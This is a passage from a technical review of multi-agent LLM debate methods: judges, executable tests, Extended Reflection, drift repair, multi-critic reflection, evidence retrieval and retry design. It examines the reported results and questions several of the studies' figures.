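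Both evaluators here switched straight to the minority's answer, which raises accuracy only if the switch is right more than half the time. GPT-4o was right in only 43% of its interventions. A retry can help even when the evaluator is right less often, because the agents may return to a right answer after a false rejection. At the earlier example's rates (g = 0.3 and h = 0.85), sending those 164 debates back would have gained about seven questions, whereas switching answers lost 24. This estimate assumes the agents would recover most of the right answers, which Hegde's model did not do. Still, it suggests that a judge too unreliable to replace an answer might be useful for requesting another attempt.

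### Tests and formal checkers

Persuasive arguments can sway a judge, but they don't affect the result of an executable test, which depends only on running the answer. Tests take little compute to run, but somebody has to write them, and they cover only the inputs that their author thought of. If the debaters' model also writes the tests, they may be based on the same misreading of the task as the answer.

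Incomplete tests accept wrong programs, and faulty tests reject correct ones. Debate transcripts revealed to Elasky and colleagues that some tests in BigCodeBench, a standard set of programming problems, didn't match the written task. So an argument that contradicts a test is sometimes a reason to inspect the test.

An automatic checker can also check for the wrong kind of error. Hegde used algebra software to check every equation in the Llama model's solutions. In 67.1% of the failed solutions, all the equations were true. The model often carried out a wrong plan correctly, as agents do when they average the two speeds on the hill. The detector, which relied partly on those equations, rejected only 12% of the answers with a wrong plan, compared with 18.3% of the right answers.

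*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks formal proof checkers above every other source of verification. The agents write a proof in a language such as Lean, and the software accepts it only if each step follows from the rules. This catches errors of logic even when all the agents share them. It doesn't ensure that the agents translated the original question correctly, and a right answer will fail if they can't write out its proof. Most of the computation goes into producing the formal proof rather than checking it, and many questions have no formal version.

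### Deciding what a person should check

A human evaluator can consult records, ask what the question was meant to achieve or notice that its wording is ambiguous. People are less likely than another language model to repeat the debaters' mistakes, but they are slow and expensive, and a confidently worded transcript can mislead them too. Ding and colleagues place human judgement well below formal checkers and executable tests, in the same broad band as model opinion. For most systems, the practical problem is choosing which answers a person should check.

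*From Debate to Decision* makes that choice from the agents' stated probabilities. Three different models each give a probability for every option, and a script averages them. The system uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off beforehand. If exactly one option clears the cut-off, the system gives that answer. If several do, a person receives the shortlist, and if none does, the person reviews the whole question.

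This rule flagged 81.9% of the 586 false consensuses when its cut-off was set to keep the right answer at least 95% of the time. In the flagged cases, the agents' probabilities still showed some doubt even though they had agreed on an answer. The rule would have let the other 106 or so wrong answers through without human review. Simple thresholds on the highest probability caught about as many false consensuses, so the doubt itself seems to matter more than the exact rule. The amount of review work depends on how many right answers the rule also flags.

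## Restarting the debate with the judge's reasons: a tested procedure

In *Is Multi-Agent Debate (MAD) the Silver Bullet?*, Chun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Extended Reflection, which sends debaters back to the debate with the judge's reasons, on programming tasks. The results include a very large gain that retries alone can't explain, but only indirect evidence about false consensus.

### From a rejection to a new attempt

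The tasks were summarising code, translating it into another programming language, and predicting a program's output or input without running it. The main benchmark for the prediction tasks was *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), a set of 800 short Python functions, each with a matching input and output. In output prediction, the model is given the function and the input and must predict the output. In input prediction, it is given the function and the output and must find any input that would produce that output.

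One of these functions removes any a's from the end of a string and then removes any e's. Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa". The string ends in e, so the first step removes nothing, and the second removes the two e's. GPT-4 wrongly answered "xxxx". Suppose that three debaters all make this mistake. Extended Reflection would then work like this:

1. The three debaters argue about the subtask, which here is to find the function's output.
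2. A judge reads their arguments and either picks a winner or declares that there is no winner.
3. If there is no winner, the judge writes feedback. Here it might point out that the string doesn't end in a, so the first step leaves it unchanged.
4. The debaters repeat the subtask with the help of the feedback.
5. The process stops when the judge picks a winner or the debaters reach the retry cap, R.

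Like Liang and colleagues' judge, this one can reject an answer that all three debaters support, but here the debaters then get a written reason and redo the subtask. If the judge also removes the a's too early, "xxxx" wins and there is no second attempt.

### What the pseudocode leaves open

Anyone reproducing the procedure has to settle several details. One of them, whether to replace the debate's history or add to it after a rejection, affects what the experiment tested. The line of pseudocode that updates the history uses an arrow, which normally means that a new value replaces the old one, but its comment says "append".

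The procedure is a restart with feedback if the new text replaces the history. If it is added to the history instead, the agents still see the three arguments for "xxxx", and the procedure is closer to reflection. The difference could matter a good deal because agents readily adopt an answer they see their peers supporting.

The "return" command, which ends the procedure and gives back an answer, is also oddly placed inside the loop that takes the debaters through the stages of the task. As written, the procedure could end after one successful stage and skip the rest. This may only be a layout mistake, but a programmer who copied it exactly would get a shorter debate than one who moved the command outside the loop.

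Chun and colleagues don't give a value for R, so it is unclear how many chances the debaters had. They also don't name a separate judge model, so the judge may have run on the same model as the debaters. If it did, it would probably miss some of the same errors.

### The failures behind the design

Chun and colleagues based their remedies on a study of 786 failed debates, which they sorted into three patterns. The counts below are calculated from their percentages and rounded.

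| Pattern | Share of failures | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ending divergence: the agents are apart when the debate closes | 59% | 464 |
| Prolonged disagreement: the agents go on disagreeing | 28% | 220 |
| Forceful agreement: the agents agree when they shouldn't | 13% | 102 |

Forceful agreement is the closest of these to false consensus. Shared hallucinations, where the agents had the same false belief, caused 49% of the forceful agreement cases (about 50 debates, or 6% of all failures). These debates resemble the socks-and-dishes problem, where both agents made the same omission.

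Extended Reflection was a response to prolonged disagreement, in which the agents have already proposed competing answers. One of those answers may be right, and the judge's reasons can help the agents choose. After a shared hallucination, the agents may not have proposed a right answer, so a procedure could do well on the 220 prolonged disagreements and still do little for the 50 debates with a shared hallucination.

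Early Termination, the other remedy that Chun and colleagues tested, cuts the debate short instead of restarting it. This is useful when the agents would otherwise diverge, and it uses fewer calls. But it can't correct a mistake that all the agents made at the start, because it gives them neither new information nor another attempt.

The share of false consensus among the failures is also probably too low. Chun and colleagues counted a debate as a failure only if the judge rejected every answer, so they left out debates in which the agents agreed on a wrong answer and the judge accepted it. Those cases are the most troublesome kind of false consensus for anyone relying on the judge. The 13% is the share of forceful agreement among only the failures that the judge noticed.

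### A gain too large for the retries

On the 800 questions of CRUXEval's output-prediction task, accuracy rose from 27.8% with the default debate to 93.2% with Extended Reflection, a gain of 65.4 percentage points. Yet the judge had rejected all the answers in only 14% of the default debates.

A retry can fix only an answer that the judge rejects. If the judge had rejected the same 14% under Extended Reflection and every retry had succeeded, the retries would have added 112 right answers and raised accuracy to 41.8%. At least 411 of the new right answers must therefore have come from something other than retries.

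The 14% is for the whole task, so the figure for these questions may have been higher, but it would have to be nearly five times as high to explain the gain. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because Gu and colleagues found that randomness in a model's replies usually changed its overall score on the 800 functions by only about 0.2 points. Debates may vary more than single replies, but they are unlikely to vary by 50 points.

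The judge may have become much stricter under Extended Reflection and sent back far more than 14% of the debates. The default judge had room to be stricter, because if it rejected 14% of answers while 72.2% were wrong, it accepted at least four out of every five wrong answers. Alternatively, the new prompts may have changed how the agents worked, or how they wrote down their answers, even in debates that needed no retry.

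The result on LiveCodeBench, another source of output-prediction questions, makes it less likely that the judge's feedback improved the agents' reasoning in general. GPT-4o's accuracy there fell from 50.1% with the default debate to 48.4% with Extended Reflection. The 1.7-point drop may well be chance, but if the feedback had made the agents so much better at following a program, accuracy should have risen at least somewhat on such a similar task.

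### Unusually low starting scores

The single-agent scores suggest that there may have been a scoring error. Chun and colleagues compared debate with chain-of-thought prompting, in which one model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their scores for GPT-4o are far below those in *CodeReasoner* (2025), a study of how to train small models to follow code. That study ran GPT-4o for comparison, using each benchmark's standard prompts. It also tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a much weaker model, without giving it this training.

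| Task | GPT-4o in the debate study | GPT-4o in *CodeReasoner* | Llama 3 8B in *CodeReasoner* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, input prediction | 34.5% | 80.6% | 42.4% |
| CRUXEval, output prediction | 15.8% | 90.5% | 39.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, output prediction | 9.9% | 84.8% | 35.1% |

Different prompts can change a score, but probably not enough to make GPT-4o worse than Llama 3 8B on all three tasks. Gu and colleagues' results support this doubt, because the older GPT-4, also using chain-of-thought prompting, scored 75% on input prediction and 81% on output prediction.

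A strict scoring script could produce scores this low even if the model's reasoning was sound. CRUXEval checks an answer by placing it in a line of Python and running the line. In the earlier example, the correct answer "xxxxaa" causes an error if the model leaves out the quotation marks. A script may also reject a right answer because the model put it inside a sentence of explanation.

If many of the low scores came from formatting, that would help explain the jump to 93.2%. Extended Reflection may have led the agents to write their answers in the form the script expected, which would have raised the score to about GPT-4o's usual level. This is a guess, but it fits the numbers better than the idea that retries repaired hundreds of reasoning failures. It would also mean that the restart added very little. The 93.2% is only 2.7 points above GPT-4o's score without debate in *CodeReasoner*,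 and a gap between two studies with different prompts is weak evidence of an improvement.

On LiveCodeBench, both kinds of debate scored far above the 9.9% single-agent baseline but more than 34 points below the 84.8% that GPT-4o scored alone in *CodeReasoner*. Whether debate helped or hurt on this task depends almost entirely on which of these two scores is the right comparison.

The translation results have a similar problem, since some of the baselines were 0%. In *Lost in Translation* (2023), GPT-4 successfully translated 79.3% of 164 Python programs into Java with a simple prompt containing only the instructions, the names of the two languages and the code. A translation succeeded if it compiled, ran without errors and passed the existing tests. Even the weakest of the seven models, Llama 2, scored 1.2%.

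*Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) examined 150 failed translations by GPT-4o and found that some of the problems lay in how the model presented its output rather than in the translation itself. For example, a Java program won't compile if the file also contains an introductory paragraph. When a baseline is 0%, it would be sensible to read a few of the rejected programs before crediting a debate with any improvement.

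### More calls but fewer tokens

The costs also suggest that Extended Reflection changed more than the retries. The totals below are for input prediction with GPT-4o, and the averages assume that each method ran on all 800 functions.

| | Default debate | Extended Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 8,000 | 9,657 |
| Tokens | 37.7 million | 26.9 million |
| Calls per question | 10 | 12.1 |
| Tokens per question | 47,100 | 33,600 |
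| Tokens per call | 4,700 | 2,800 |

The number of calls rose by 21%, as expected if some debates were repeated. The 1,657 extra calls are enough for about 166 retries of ten calls each, or roughly one for every five questions. But the number of tokens fell by 29%, which is surprising for a procedure meant to add attempts. If every question had begun with a default debate, those first attempts alone would have used about 37.7 million tokens, so the first attempts must have used fewer tokens than default debates.

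The two oddities in the pseudocode might explain this. If the debaters' history is replaced instead of extended, later prompts are shorter. If each call's prompt includes every earlier message, the prompts in a ten-call debate include 45 messages in total, while those in two separate five-call debates include only 20. A "return" inside the stage loop could also save tokens by skipping later stages. Neither explanation is certain, but either would mean that Extended Reflection differed from the default debate from the start, rather than only adding retries to it.

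Running Extended Reflection with its own prompts and history rules, but only one attempt per question, could separate the effects of the redesign from those of the retries. Any improvement over the default debate would come from the redesign, and any further improvement with R set to two or more would come from the retries. Checking all the saved answers with a more forgiving script would show how much of the improvement was due to formatting.

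On input prediction, Extended Reflection scored 4.2 points higher than SemCoder, the specialised single-agent method in the comparison, but used about 26 times as many tokens. *SemCoder* (2024) describes a model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained partly on written explanations of how programs run. A token from a model of that size normally costs much less than one from GPT-4o, so Extended Reflection could cost more than 26 times as much. SemCoder was also not an especially strong competitor. In *CodeReasoner*'s tests, it scored 65.1% on input prediction, 15.5 points below GPT-4o working alone.

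Chun and colleagues also summarise the value of each method as an "average ROI" (return on investment). This figure is hard to interpret because it averages quantities in different units. Changing one of the units would change the average, and could change which method looks best, even though the debates were the same.

A gain of 4.2 points on 800 questions is about 34 more right answers. Extended Reflection used roughly 26 million more tokens than SemCoder to get them, or about 770,000 tokens for each additional right answer.

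## Smaller interventions: redo one turn, add advice, or reflect with several critics

Extended Reflection sends the debaters through the whole subtask again, which seems wasteful if the debate went well for several rounds before one mistake. A smaller repair either deletes only the bad round or keeps it and adds advice. In other repairs, several critics diagnose the failure before the next attempt, or a search supplies facts that none of the agents knew.

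### Measuring when a debate gets worse

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied debates that lose ground as they go on, which they call problem drift. Three agents discussed each problem for seven rounds, or "turns" in the paper's terms. In the main experiments, they voted on an answer at the end of every round, whether or not they already agreed. In 99% of cases they first agreed within two rounds, so most of each debate came after an agreement. The measure of drift, FOCUS, compares each round's answer with the one before:

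FOCUS in round r = score after round r − score after round r − 1

The score runs from 0 to 1. On a multiple-choice question it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so FOCUS is −1 when the agents switch from a right answer to a wrong one, +1 when they switch from wrong to right, and 0 when the score stays the same. The sum of FOCUS over several rounds is the last score minus the first, because the scores in between cancel out. A negative sum means the debate has drifted. If the sum later returns to zero or above, the debate has recovered.

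In one of these debates, the agents had to count the ways Fernando could allocate the three lunches and three dinners in his weekly meal plan. The cafeteria closes at weekends, and he eats dinner at home on Fridays. He can choose three of five days for lunch (10 ways) and three of four for dinner (4 ways), which makes 40. The agents' first vote was right. In the second round, one agent's message broke down into repeated phrases, and another agent argued that Friday had to be a lunch day, which left two lunches to place on four days and gave a total of 24. The agents switched their vote to 24, which was wrong and wasn't one of the five options, so FOCUS for the round was −1.

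FOCUS doesn't detect an answer that was wrong from the start. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects, 8.7% of debates ended worse than they began and 4.0% ended better, but 35.7% were wrong after every round, about four times as many as lost a right answer. The socks-and-dishes problem would be among those that were always wrong, with a FOCUS of zero in every round. Repairing drift therefore addresses only a small part of false consensus.

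Drift seems far more common in writing tasks such as translation and summarising, affecting 75–89% of debates, compared with 7–21% for other tasks. But writing tasks are scored by how closely a text resembles a reference version, so a harmless change of wording can count as drift.

These figures come from Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model. In a supplementary run with the newer GPT-5 mini, none of the 355 MMLU-Pro debates was right throughout, and 209 ended worse than they began. A scoring problem seems a more likely explanation than the model never keeping a right answer for seven rounds.

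### Redoing the bad round or adding advice

Regeneration deletes the messages of the drifting round and has the agents write that round again. In the meal-plan debate, they would return to the end of the first round, with 40 as the current answer. Their replies are partly random, so the new round can turn out differently. The system redoes a round only once.

The other method, DRIFTPolicy, keeps the bad round. A fourth agent reads the recent discussion and writes one message on how to improve it. The debate then continues with 24 as the current answer. This agent works from a list of common faults. Eight specialists used the same list to label 170 excerpts from drifting debates. They most often chose lack of progress (60 excerpts), poor feedback (45) and lack of clarity (43), which includes overanalysis. In 29 excerpts they found none of the listed faults.

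Lack of progress makes an answer worse only if an agent changes it. Becker and colleagues observed that agents with little left to discuss tend to propose small changes, some of which are harmful.

The researchers used the known right answers to identify each drifting round, so they could test the repairs separately from drift detection. Without any repair, an average of 49.0 out of 373 MMLU-Pro debates drifted at some point. Advice reduced this to 39.7 (a 19% cut) and regeneration to 35.7 (27%). The paper's abstract reports a 31% cut for advice, which doesn't match these counts.

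It is also unclear how advice could have lowered the count. The adviser steps in only after a round has drifted, and by then the debate already counts as drifting. Unless the agents voted again after reading the advice, the drop was probably chance, which is plausible because the result for advice had a standard deviation of 6.2 debates across three runs.

Regeneration doesn't have this problem, because it removes the bad round. Yet it reduced the number of debates that drifted by only slightly more than a quarter, even though the trigger never raised a false alarm and the agents had held the right answer one round earlier. Some of the redone rounds presumably went wrong again, and other debates may have drifted later.

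### When a judge has to detect the drift

In normal use nobody knows the right answer, so a judge model has to detect the drift. DRIFTJudge, another copy of the debaters' model, compares the answers from two consecutive rounds and flags drift if it judges the earlier one better.

On MMLU-Pro, this judge caught 57% of the drifting rounds (its recall) and left 92% of the other rounds alone. But because drift is rare, only 15% of its alarms were right (its precision). These figures are consistent with about 24 in every 1,000 rounds drifting. The judge would then catch 14 of those 24 and flag 78 of the other 976, so 78 of its 92 alarms would be false. Its overall accuracy was 91%, while a judge that never raised an alarm would have scored about 98%.

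At those rates, roughly one false alarm occurs for every two seven-round debates. When that happens, regeneration deletes a round that did no damage, while advice adds a message from an adviser. The adviser's instructions begin by stating that the discussion "is going badly" and give it no option to reply that nothing is wrong.

Some false alarms may still help. If the answer was wrong both before and after the round, redoing the round gives the agents another chance. Other false alarms could undo a correction, because the judge may prefer an old wrong answer to a new right one. Li and colleagues score an intervention by both the collapses it prevents and the corrections it loses. That would be a sensible test here, but Becker and colleagues don't separate these two effects.

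They do report accuracy after the first and seventh rounds when the judge triggers the repairs. In the table, "consensus" means that the agents take turns editing a shared draft instead of voting.

| Model and decision rule | No repair | Judge and advice | Judge and regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, voting | 60.3% → 55.7% | 63.3% → 60.1% | 59.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, consensus | 59.7% → 57.5% | 60.8% → 56.7% | 61.2% → 57.8% |
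| Qwen2-7B, voting | 42.9% → 39.2% | 40.2% → 39.4% | 42.3% → 38.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, consensus | 43.6% → 41.2% | 41.9% → 39.5% | 39.7% → 35.7% |

With voting, regeneration reduced Llama's accuracy loss from 4.65 to 2.59 points, and advice reduced it to 3.13. For the weaker Qwen model, the reported loss fell from 3.66 to 0.08 points with advice. The paper's accuracies give 0.80, so 0.08 may be an error. Qwen's final accuracy was 39.4% with advice and 39.2% without it, so its loss was smaller mainly because the run with advice started lower.

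The runs already differed in accuracy after the first round. Those differences are chance, since no repair can happen until the judge has two rounds to compare, and they are as large as most of the repairs' apparent effects. Llama with advice finished 4.5 points above Llama without it, but it was already 3 points ahead after the first round. Under consensus, the repairs mostly increased the loss of accuracy. In all twelve cases, stopping after the first round would have given more accurate answers than continuing to the seventh.

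The judge and advice together added 8.5% to computing time, and the judge and regeneration added 17%. Most of the extra calls probably come from the judge, which compares six pairs of rounds in a seven-round debate. An alarm occurs about once every two debates, and it requires one message for advice, or three new replies and another vote for regeneration.

A trained detector might raise fewer false alarms. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried to predict one round ahead whether agents would agree too early. A judge model's warnings were right 46% of the time, barely above the 44% of debates that had the problem. A small classifier was right 60% of the time and caught 69% of the cases. It used disagreement, changes of answer and stated confidence, but not the content of the arguments. Pitre and colleagues haven't tested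 whether acting on the warnings improves the answers.

### Having several critics diagnose the failure

Advice during a debate has to be brief, but after a failed attempt there is time for a fuller diagnosis. Reflexion, introduced by Shinn and colleagues in 2023, is a simple version with one agent. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator marks the attempt as a success or a failure. After a failure, the model writes a note on what went wrong and what to try next, and the agent reads all its notes so far before trying again.

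Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) reproduced this method in *MAR* and found that the notes often repeated the original mistake. One note changed the task. The agent had to write a function called "double_the_difference", which adds up the squares of the odd positive numbers in a list. After a failed attempt, the note described the function as doubling the difference between the elements, apparently a literal reading of the name, and the second program was further from the task than the first.

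Multi-Agent Reflexion replaces the single note-writer with several critics. For factual questions, a verifier looks for unsupported claims, a sceptic questions the assumptions, a logician checks the exact wording of the question, and a creative thinker looks for other readings. Each critic writes a diagnosis, and the critics then respond to one another for at most two rounds. A judge combines their views into one piece of advice, which goes into the agent's memory. A single agent still makes the next attempt, so the debate takes place between attempts.

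All the roles used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. On 100 difficult questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the agent scored 32% without reflection, 44% with Reflexion and 47% with the critics. The critics' advantage over Reflexion is three questions, which could easily be due to chance. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the scores were 67.1%, 76.4% and 82.6%, in the same order.

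The programming gain is larger, but the comparison favours the critics because the panel version allowed three attempts per problem and the researchers' Reflexion protocol allowed only two. Reflexion's one retry fixed about 28% of the programs that had failed. If a second retry had fixed the same share of the remaining failures, Reflexion would have reached about 83%, slightly above the panel's score. That estimate is probably too high, since the remaining problems were probably harder, but the extra attempt could still account for much of the gain.

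On both benchmarks, the evaluator also used the information that determined the final score. It compared the agent's answer with the reference answer on HotPotQA and ran the hidden tests on HumanEval. It therefore rejected every answer that would have scored as wrong and none that would have scored as right, so a retry could not lower the score. The results show how much reflection helps when rejections are reliable, and the gains would be smaller with a judge model.

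Even this evaluator rejected correct answers, because HotPotQA requires almost the exact wording of the reference. One question was about a brewery based in Escondido, California. The evaluator rejected the agent's answer, "Stone Brewing Co", because the reference was "Stone Brewing". After four rounds of criticism, the agent was still searching for another brewery, and it ran out of steps without answering. On another question, the agent answered "women's interest magazines" five times, and the evaluator rejected it each time because the reference also included the word "fortnightly". The diagnoses could hardly help in these cases because the agent's original answers were already correct.

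Ozer and colleagues say their method makes 300–400 calls per task, about three times as many as Reflexion. Their published settings seem to need fewer. With four critics and two rounds, each failure takes at least eight messages and a summary, and a question that fails every time goes through this four times. That is a few dozen calls plus the agent's own searches, so the 300–400 figure may include repeated requests. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 81.7% on HumanEval without any reflection.

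### Bringing in outside evidence

Critics that run on the same model as the agent can help it use what it knows, but it takes a source such as search to add a fact the model lacks. Pitre and colleagues compared debates with and without search on the same questions from HotPotQA and a similar test. Search reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven, assigning roles or putting one agent in charge had no reliable effect on the overall failure rate.

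Wang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Break*, gave two debaters a shared pool of evidence. Before the debate, a script searches Wikipedia and Google for the question and saves about ten passages. Each agent selects up to three of them before every message. From the second round on, it sees its own previous answer when choosing, then reads the other agent's answer before replying. A judge ends the debate when the two agree; otherwise it stops after three rounds.

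Agents that choose their own evidence can still correct their mistakes. In one example, an agent gave a wrong answer in the first round without using any passage. In the next round, it selected a passage about that answer, the rock band Screaming Trees, and another that supported the right answer, and then corrected itself.

The study reports how often the agents agreed and how often they agreed on the right answer. The difference is the rate of false consensus. The averages below cover five sets of questions.

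| Model | False consensus without evidence | False consensus with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B | 40.7% | 31.3% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 42.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.3% | 19.5% |

With the largest Qwen model, the agents agreed on 97.9% of questions without evidence and 96.3% with it, so the evidence mostly changed which answer they agreed on. The method also used 27.5% fewer output tokens than an ordinary debate because the judge stopped many debates early. This figure excludes the tokens the agents read in the passages.

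The pool stays the same throughout the debate, which is a weakness if the first search missed the relevant fact. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents search again in every round. One agent searches a store of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. After reading its opponent's answer, each agent can write a new query and receives three documents. When the agents checked a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott, their first queries returned only single-season figures. A later query for his career total of runs batted in returned 1,860, which settled the claim.

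Agreement alone doesn't end a Tool-MAD debate. A model breaks each agent's answer into statements and calculates the share that the retrieved documents support. A second score measures whether the answer addresses the claim. If the agents agree but either one scores below 0.7 for support or 0.8 for relevance, they search and answer again, and after three rounds a judge decides. This is one of the few designs in which agents look for new evidence when their unanimous answer fails a check. The check can't detect a false document, though, because an answer that repeats it will score well.

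The pseudocode could also mislead anyone copying the method, because it adds each round's scores to a running total before comparing them with the thresholds. If it is followed literally, two rounds with support scores of 0.4 would together pass the 0.7 threshold. The written description suggests that each round should pass separately.

With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD averaged 71.0% on four sets of 200 claims. Wang and colleagues' method averaged 68.0%, and Liang and colleagues' debate, which has no search, averaged 52.9%. With Llama-3.3-70B, the averages were 74.0%, 56.5% and 45.9%. Most of the improvement seems to come from having evidence, especially from two different sources. In the GPT-4o-mini tests, two agents without tools averaged 51.8%, two with the same tool about 63%, and two with different tools 71.0%. Rewriting the queries added only 1.4 points on average. The support and relevance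 check raised accuracy on all four sets, by up to 4.5 points.

Jeong and colleagues don't report the number of calls or tokens. Each agent needs an extra call per round to write its query, and the scoring requires several more.

These systems supply evidence from the first round. Evidence may help much less once the agents have settled on an answer. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, showed Llama 3 agents the final answer of a debate and invited them to challenge it. Adding relevant Wikipedia text made no noticeable difference to how often they did so, and the answers they proposed instead were no better overall. But nobody had told these agents that an evaluator had rejected the answer. One of the four tests also supplied a passage with every question, so the Wikipedia text could add little there.

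Pitre and colleagues found a similar pattern in failed debates. Agents that had agreed too early later ignored a search or tool result in 11.6% of cases, 2.8 times the rate in comparable debates without early agreement. This is a correlation, and harder questions might cause both problems. Still, it suggests running the search before the agents exchange answers.

Some designs do the opposite to save money. Under one rule in *MAD-Fact* (2025), agents may search before the first round, but they must search only if they then disagree. If three agents make the same mistake without searching, the system outputs their answer immediately.

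The table compares the interventions. The calls listed are those added to an ordinary debate or, for the critics, to a single agent's first attempt.

| Intervention | Trigger | What the agents see next | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate one round | A judge prefers the previous round's answer | The debate as it stood before the bad round | One per comparison; three replies and a new vote per alarm |
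| Add advice | A judge prefers the previous round's answer | The bad round and one message of advice | One per comparison; one message per alarm |
| Reflect with four critics | The evaluator rejects the attempt | The question and the critics' agreed diagnosis | At least nine per failure, plus the new attempt |
| Share a pool of evidence | None; the search comes before the debate | The other agent's answer and up to three chosen passages | One per agent per round to choose passages, plus the judge |
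| Search again each round | The agents disagree, or their answers score too low | The other agent's answer and three new documents | One per agent per round to write a query, plus scoring |

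## Whether the second attempt should see the first

When an evaluator rejects an answer, the designer can restart the agents from scratch, restart them with feedback, or have them reflect on the failed answer. Showing the agents less of the first attempt reduces the influence of its mistakes but may withhold useful information. The best-controlled tests of this choice mostly involve single agents that write code and multi-agent systems that divide up a task instead of debating it, so they are only indirect evidence about debate. Their results also conflict.

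### Separating feedback from luck

A retry can succeed by luck, because a model's replies are partly random. Comparing reflection with a single attempt therefore credits reflection with gains that a second attempt might also have produced without seeing the first. Olausson, Inala and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). They compared self-repair, in which a model explains why its program failed and then rewrites it, with generating the same number of programs from scratch.

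GPT-4 solved 5% more programming problems when it wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once than when it wrote twenty from scratch. When it wrote only two programs and repaired each up to ten times, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 fresh programs. Varied starting points therefore mattered more than extra repairs. The quality of the explanation also mattered, since the share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6% when human programmers, rather than GPT-4, explained the bugs.

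Comparing methods at an equal number of attempts still doesn't show which part of the feedback is useful. To find out, researchers use a placebo, a message that looks like feedback but contains nothing useful about the failure. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) describes making one by either removing the details of the error or replacing them with those of an error from another task.

### Anchoring on a failed answer

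Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, removed the details. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of small open models, attempted 378 short Python problems, with up to eight retries on each one they failed. The table gives the share of problems solved by the end, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| What the model saw on a retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original problem | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
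| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong (placebo) | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and its test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The failed program, its test results and a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Seeing the failed program without any details of the failure lowered scores by 6.1 points at the smallest size and 6.9 at the middle one. At 7B, the differences were within chance. The real test results included a failing input with its expected and actual outputs, but they gave no detectable improvement over the placebo at any size. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found instead that, in the small code models it tested, facts from running the failed program helped more than a placebo did, although showing the program again did not help by itself.

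Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, a model's tendency to stay close to an answer already in its prompt. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. Asking models to diagnose the failure first cut these near-copies by about a third. But at the smallest model size, diagnosing first used 5.5 times as many output tokens as starting afresh and still solved fewer problems.

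The harm seems to come from the model's own failed answer rather than from the longer prompt. Verma gave the small models two solved examples from other tasks, which added about as much code as a failed program. These examples made no detectable difference. The harm also appeared in DeepSeek-Coder, a model family from another developer.

Across six model configurations, the penalty shrank as first attempts improved, with a correlation of 0.96. That correlation overstates the effect of model strength. A better model has fewer failures to retry, so even a constant penalty per failure would look smaller when averaged over all 378 problems. As a share of failed problems only, the placebo's penalty was 14–18% for the four weakest configurations, 11% for the next and 7% for the strongest. The penalty still declines by this measure, but the evidence for that comes from only the two strongest configurations.

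Models also repeated themselves in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), where they revised texts to meet exact requirements, such as a set length, and a checker reported precisely how each draft fell short. Depending on the task, 79–90% of failed runs contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small agents that repeat a software command they have just seen fail. Replacing the command in the record with a bare note that the attempt had failed helped, which suggests that the text of the failed command caused the problem.

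However, staying close to a failed attempt is sometimes right. *Rehearse* (2026) studied agents choosing their next machine-learning experiment. A rule that always picked the option least like past failures chose correctly only 52.4% of the time, because the right move was often a small change to something that hadn't worked, such as raising a setting after lowering it had failed. A model that read the results of the earlier experiments was right in 83.5% of the cases where it made a choice.

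Both situations occur in debates. The hill puzzle needs a different method, while the socks-and-dishes answer needs only a small edit.

### Reflection without a diagnosis

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested retries on multi-agent systems in *Repair or Resample?*. They collected 536 failures from three frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, whose agents worked together on web tasks such as finding information or editing a page. All three frameworks ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. Each method had up to three attempts at each failed task.

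Reruns that did not see the first attempt fixed 37 failures (6.90%), self-reflection fixed 23 (4.29%) and a critic fixed 20 (3.73%). None of the differences within a framework was statistically significant, so the results give no evidence that seeing the first attempt helped and only weak evidence that it hurt.

But the agents had very little to reflect on. In the self-reflection condition, they saw their failed final answer and were asked to think about why it might be wrong. The "critic" was the same paragraph for every failure, which told them to verify assumptions, check the evidence and correct unsupported claims. Neither condition told the agents what was wrong with their answer, so the experiment was close to a test of asking agents to reflect without giving them specific feedback.

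The call counts are another reason for doubt. The 499 failures that blank reruns didn't fix should have taken 1,497 attempts, but the logs show only 1,021 calls for the whole condition. Either the logs missed some calls or many attempts ended before the agents had done any work. At least one of the successes was a guess. The question was how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the agents in a blank rerun gave the accepted answer, 30%, while acknowledging that they had relied on general historical patterns. With reflection or the critic, the agents replied that they couldn't determine the rate.

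Luan and colleagues also tried a more specific repair. They used a set of rules and a model judge to look for a suspicious step, such as an ignored error or a repeated action. The system replayed the recorded run up to that step, described the symptom to the agent and let the run continue. One such intervention fixed 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% for generic advice at a random step. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the chosen step from that of the advice, but together they fixed far more failures than a general request to reflect.

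### Feedback that names the defect
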